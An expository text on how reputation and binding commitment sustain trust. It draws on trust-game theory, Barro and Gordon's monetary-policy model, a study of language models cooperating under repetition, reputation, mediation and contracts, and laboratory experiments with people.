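Alice learns a little more if selfish people differ in how patient they are. If Bob resists a temptation of 0.5, he is either honest or has a δ of at least a third. To trust him with a temptation of 9, she needs to know he is honest or his δ is at least 0.9. She could raise the stakes gradually, but each success reassures her only about temptations no larger than those he has already faced. If he expects a much larger deal later, he has an extra reason to behave well in the small ones.

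If Bob's program is readable, Alice can check what it would do at a temptation of 20 before offering him the deal. She has to understand the code and know that it is the code that will run. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes hardware that helps with verifying what will run. A "trusted execution environment" isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and even from the computer's owner, and lets outsiders verify cryptographically which code is running inside. This makes it harder for Bob to swap programs after Alice has inspected one, though researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

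Reputation has an advantage over commitment when nobody has specified in advance what Bob should do. If a flood ruins half of Alice's goods, their contract may not specify whether he should sell the rest quickly or wait for her instructions. His later partners can still judge whether he acted decently, which gives him a reason to. This works only if they roughly agree on what counts as decent conduct, and their private opinions can diverge over time.

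Reputation also works without an authority that can punish. Bracht and Feltovich point out that trust games tend to arise where no such authority exists or its powers are limited, since otherwise it could simply impose the better outcome. An authority that sets fines also needs to know roughly how much people gain by cheating, while partners who share records don't. But keeping accurate records may still require a third party.

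### Rules and reputation in monetary policy

Few outsiders can force a government to keep a promise, so economists have studied how well reputation can replace a binding rule. In *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that even a government that wants what its citizens want can do better by binding itself to a rule than by choosing what looks best in each period.

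The argument depends on the government gaining from unexpected inflation, which may lower unemployment for a while and shrinks the government's debts in real terms. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, note that the United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. But people who understand this temptation come to expect higher inflation, and then it doesn't surprise them.

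In their model, the policymaker wants to minimise a cost that rises with inflation and falls with surprise inflation. In convenient units, the cost in each period is

π²/2 − *m*(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and *m* is the value of one point of surprise. Once expectations are fixed, the policymaker's best choice is π = *m*, whatever people expected. If *m* is 10, there are three possible results:

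| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker chooses freely and people foresee it | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| A binding rule requires zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The policymaker promises zero inflation and cheats | 0% | 10% | −50 |

The ability to commit is therefore worth 50 per period to the government. Barro and Gordon's earlier paper, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981), treats discretion, or free choice, as a rule that guarantees nothing about future behaviour. So a government that can commit could always choose discretion.

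Without that power, the policymaker can announce a rule and rely on its reputation. Barro and Gordon suppose that people believe the announcement if inflation in the previous period was what they had expected. If it wasn't, they expect 10 per cent inflation for one period and then trust the policymaker again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation brings the policymaker a gain of 50 now and a loss of 50δ in the next period. Since δ is less than 1, the gain is always larger, so nobody would believe the promise.

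A less ambitious promise can work. If the announced rate is *r*, cheating gains (10−*r*)²/2 and costs δ(100−*r*²)/2 in the next period. The policymaker keeps the promise if

*r* ≥ 10(1−δ)/(1+δ).

| δ | Lowest believable inflation | Share of the rule's value that reputation recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 99.7% |

Barro and Gordon describe the outcome as a weighted average of discretion and the ideal rule, closer to discretion when the policymaker cares less about the future. Reputation recovers a large share of the benefit of commitment because harm in this model depends on the square of inflation, so a little inflation does very little harm.

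Whether the government keeps a promise of zero inflation also depends on how long people would withhold their trust if it broke the promise. If they never trusted it again, breaking the promise would lead to a loss of 50δ/(1−δ), so the government would keep it whenever δ is at least a half. Barro and Gordon accept that other equilibria have punishments of different lengths. Permanent discretion is also an equilibrium, and a government can't choose which equilibrium its citizens expect.

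Wars and supply shocks can make surprise inflation more valuable, raising the stakes past the limit that reputation can support. If *m* triples to 30 for one period, cheating on a promise of zero inflation gains 450 instead of 50. At δ = 0.9, the loss from permanent distrust is exactly 450, so any larger shock would make cheating worthwhile. A binding rule would still hold, but it might prevent a useful response. *Inflationary Finance Under Discretion and Rules* (Barro, 1982) distinguishes simple rules from rules that specify a response to every contingency. A simple rule captures some of the benefit of commitment but lacks the useful flexibility of discretion.

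### Language models with different mechanisms

Reputation and commitment have rarely been tested with the same players in the same games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first comparative study of such mechanisms. The players were six language models, each instructed to maximise its own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counts as two because it was run both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

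The models played four games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with *g* = *l* = 1, and another was a trust game in which both players choose at the same time. In a three-player public goods game, each player could contribute to a pool that grew by half before everyone shared it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and each does best by slightly undercutting the other, which pushes both towards $2.

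Tewolde and colleagues added four kinds of mechanism: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Under repetition, each model kept the same partners, while under reputation it got new partners every round and saw their recent history. One version of reputation showed only the partners' own past rounds, and the other added the past rounds of their earlier partners, and so on. Repetition and reputation both used δ = 0.8 and a three-round history. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed mediators or payment terms, voted on them, and played one round under the winning proposal.

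The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average | Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
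| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' history | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not run |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' history | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Not run |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, but mostly because of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, repetition did better than contracts. Changing partners reduced cooperation in every game, and showing more of the history reduced it slightly further each time. Under standing and similar rules, more history should help, because those rules rely on knowing whom a partner refused to help. The models may have handled the longer histories badly.

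The large differences surprised Tewolde and colleagues, because they had proved that every mechanism can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. The proof adapts grim trigger to each mechanism. It shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, and universal defection is still an equilibrium.

Tewolde and colleagues' proof is also weaker for the kind of reputation they tested, in which players see only recent rounds. The threat to punish is credible when players see complete histories, including those of earlier partners, but with only recent rounds visible, players might not want to carry it out. Repetition with a short history has the same weakness. Their Prisoner's Dilemma, with *g* and *l* both 1, also lies exactly on the boundary of Heller and Mohlin's two conditions for cooperation among strangers, *g* < *l* and *g* < (1+*l*)/2. Stricter theories than the existence proof therefore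 gave some reason to expect reputation to do worse.

The models' behaviour suggests how reputation failed. In the first round with reputation, when there was no history to see, most of them defected at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. They then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so they had little reason to build a good record.

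Contracts and mediators needed only one good proposal to work. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. The two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts. Contracts also moved money between players. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56.

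Selection results are missing for reputation, which matters a good deal because repetition rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under selection as the less successful models disappeared. Simulating selection requires knowing what each model earns against every combination of the others, and the researchers could not sensibly work this out for reputation because partners changed every round. Reputation might also have risen under selection, or the models' reluctance to reward good records might have kept it low.

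The experiment also gave contracts and mediators perfect enforcement at no cost. It therefore shows how well these models use a commitment device that works, but in practice such a device may be expensive or unavailable. With only three runs of each combination, individual results may not be statistically significant, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on the averages. The margins of error on the two reputation scores are 0.14 and 0.10, and they reflect differences between the four games. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones could behave differently, especially where the failures came from confusion over long histories.

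### Experiments with people

Even with a short record, people have done much better than these models. In Bracht and Feltovich's trust game, an investor could keep 2 or send it to a trustee, who received 8 and returned half or kept everything. After five ordinary rounds, some of the 240 subjects played ten more in which the investor saw the trustee's last decision, a nonbinding message from the trustee, or both.

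| What the investor saw | Invested | Trustee returned half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 41% |
| A message | 41% | 40% |
| The last decision | 63% | 82% |
| Both | 71% | 88% |

Investors sent their money 83 per cent of the time when they saw that the trustee had returned half, and 18 per cent when they saw that he had kept everything. But trustees' good conduct fell sharply in the last round or two, to about the level seen without records. *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts* also finds that past behaviour matters more than nonbinding pledges.

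Backing a promise with money changes the trustee's incentives. In *Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007), the trustee put money into escrow before the investor decided, and lost it if he then kept everything. With the payoffs above, the trustee gains 4 by keeping everything instead of returning half, so a deposit of more than 4 makes returning half the better choice, even in the last round. The results were efficient when trustees chose a high enough deposit. When they didn't, or couldn't, investment was still substantial, but it was well below the efficient level and declined over time. Bracht and Feltovich tested records and deposits in separate experiments, so it is hard to say which had the larger effect.

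*The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that combined binding wage promises with records of workers' past performance. The experimental labour market had seven employers and ten workers and lasted fifteen periods. Employers offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, but workers could choose any effort after accepting. In the weakest setting, employers could also pay less than promised, and nobody could recognise a past partner. A second setting made the wage binding. A third also let employers track the performance of workers they had employed before.

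The researchers also varied trust by showing employers, before the experiment, real examples of either trustworthy or untrustworthy workers from earlier sessions. In the weakest setting, this made no difference, because employers rarely paid what they had promised and workers soon stopped making much effort. When wages were binding, trusting employers offered more and got more effort in return. But the extra effort didn't cover the extra wages on average, and their offers gradually fell.

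Trust had a large and stable effect only when employers had both binding wages and records. Trusting employers offered high wages, learned which workers responded with high effort, and kept making those workers good offers. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start, so they never learned this. Bartling and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which both patterns are equilibria and initial trust determines which one emerges. They find that stronger enforcement made trust matter more, but also confirm that strong enough enforcement can replace it.

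The result shows that contracts and records can complement each other. The contract fixed the wage, which was easy to specify, and the record covered effort, which the contract couldn't control. However, none of the three settings had records without binding wages, so they can't show how much records would have achieved alone. Effort fell sharply near the end, as it usually does when a reputation is about to lose its value.

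### Using both

A record can make a promise credible, and the promise makes the record easier to interpret. In Barro and Gordon's model, the government is not bound by the inflation rate it announces, but people can compare that rate with actual inflation, recognise a broken promise and stop believing the next one.

A deposit and a record can also add to each other. If Bob loses a deposit *F* as well as all later cooperation when he cheats, the largest temptation they can deter together is

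*F* + δ/(1−δ).

At δ = 0.9, a deposit of 3 raises the limit from 9 to 12, so the deposit needs to cover only the part of the temptation that his record doesn't cover.

However, contracts can weaken reputation by reducing what people lose when they damage it. Suppose partners who no longer trust Bob will still deal with him under a strict contract, which gives him 0.8 per round instead of 1. If he cheats in an informal deal, he loses only 0.2 in each later round, so at δ = 0.9 concern for his reputation can deter him only if the gain from cheating is at most 1.8. Better courts could therefore make some informal agreements harder to sustain, even while helping people who have no reputation.

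An agent can also use a commitment to switch off its reputation. Schlegel and Sun suggest that a software agent bargaining on trusted hardware could commit to forgetting past offers. It then couldn't carry out threats that depend on remembering those offers, and the two sides might agree sooner.

Formal rules may also change how people feel about cooperating. Bracht and Feltovich report that people in experiments often cooperate more than theory predicts when no mechanism encourages it, but only as much as predicted, or less, when one does. Elinor Ostrom, summarising this research in 2000, concluded that rules imposed from outside tend to "crowd out" cooperation that people would have offered anyway. Other experiments found no such effect, and neither did Bracht and Feltovich when they let investors see past decisions. They suspect that the framing mattered, because their instructions presented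 the record as information rather than as a way to make people cooperate.

Enforcement could also crowd out trust without changing anyone's feelings. If a penalty is large enough to make everybody comply, honest and selfish people act alike, and Alice learns nothing about Bob from his compliance. When the penalty disappears, she has no more reason to trust him than a stranger. In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, enforcement had the opposite effect because it bound the employers and left the workers free. A worker who made a real effort in return for a guaranteed wage gave some evidence that he was trustworthy, which he couldn't have done if the contract had forced him to work.
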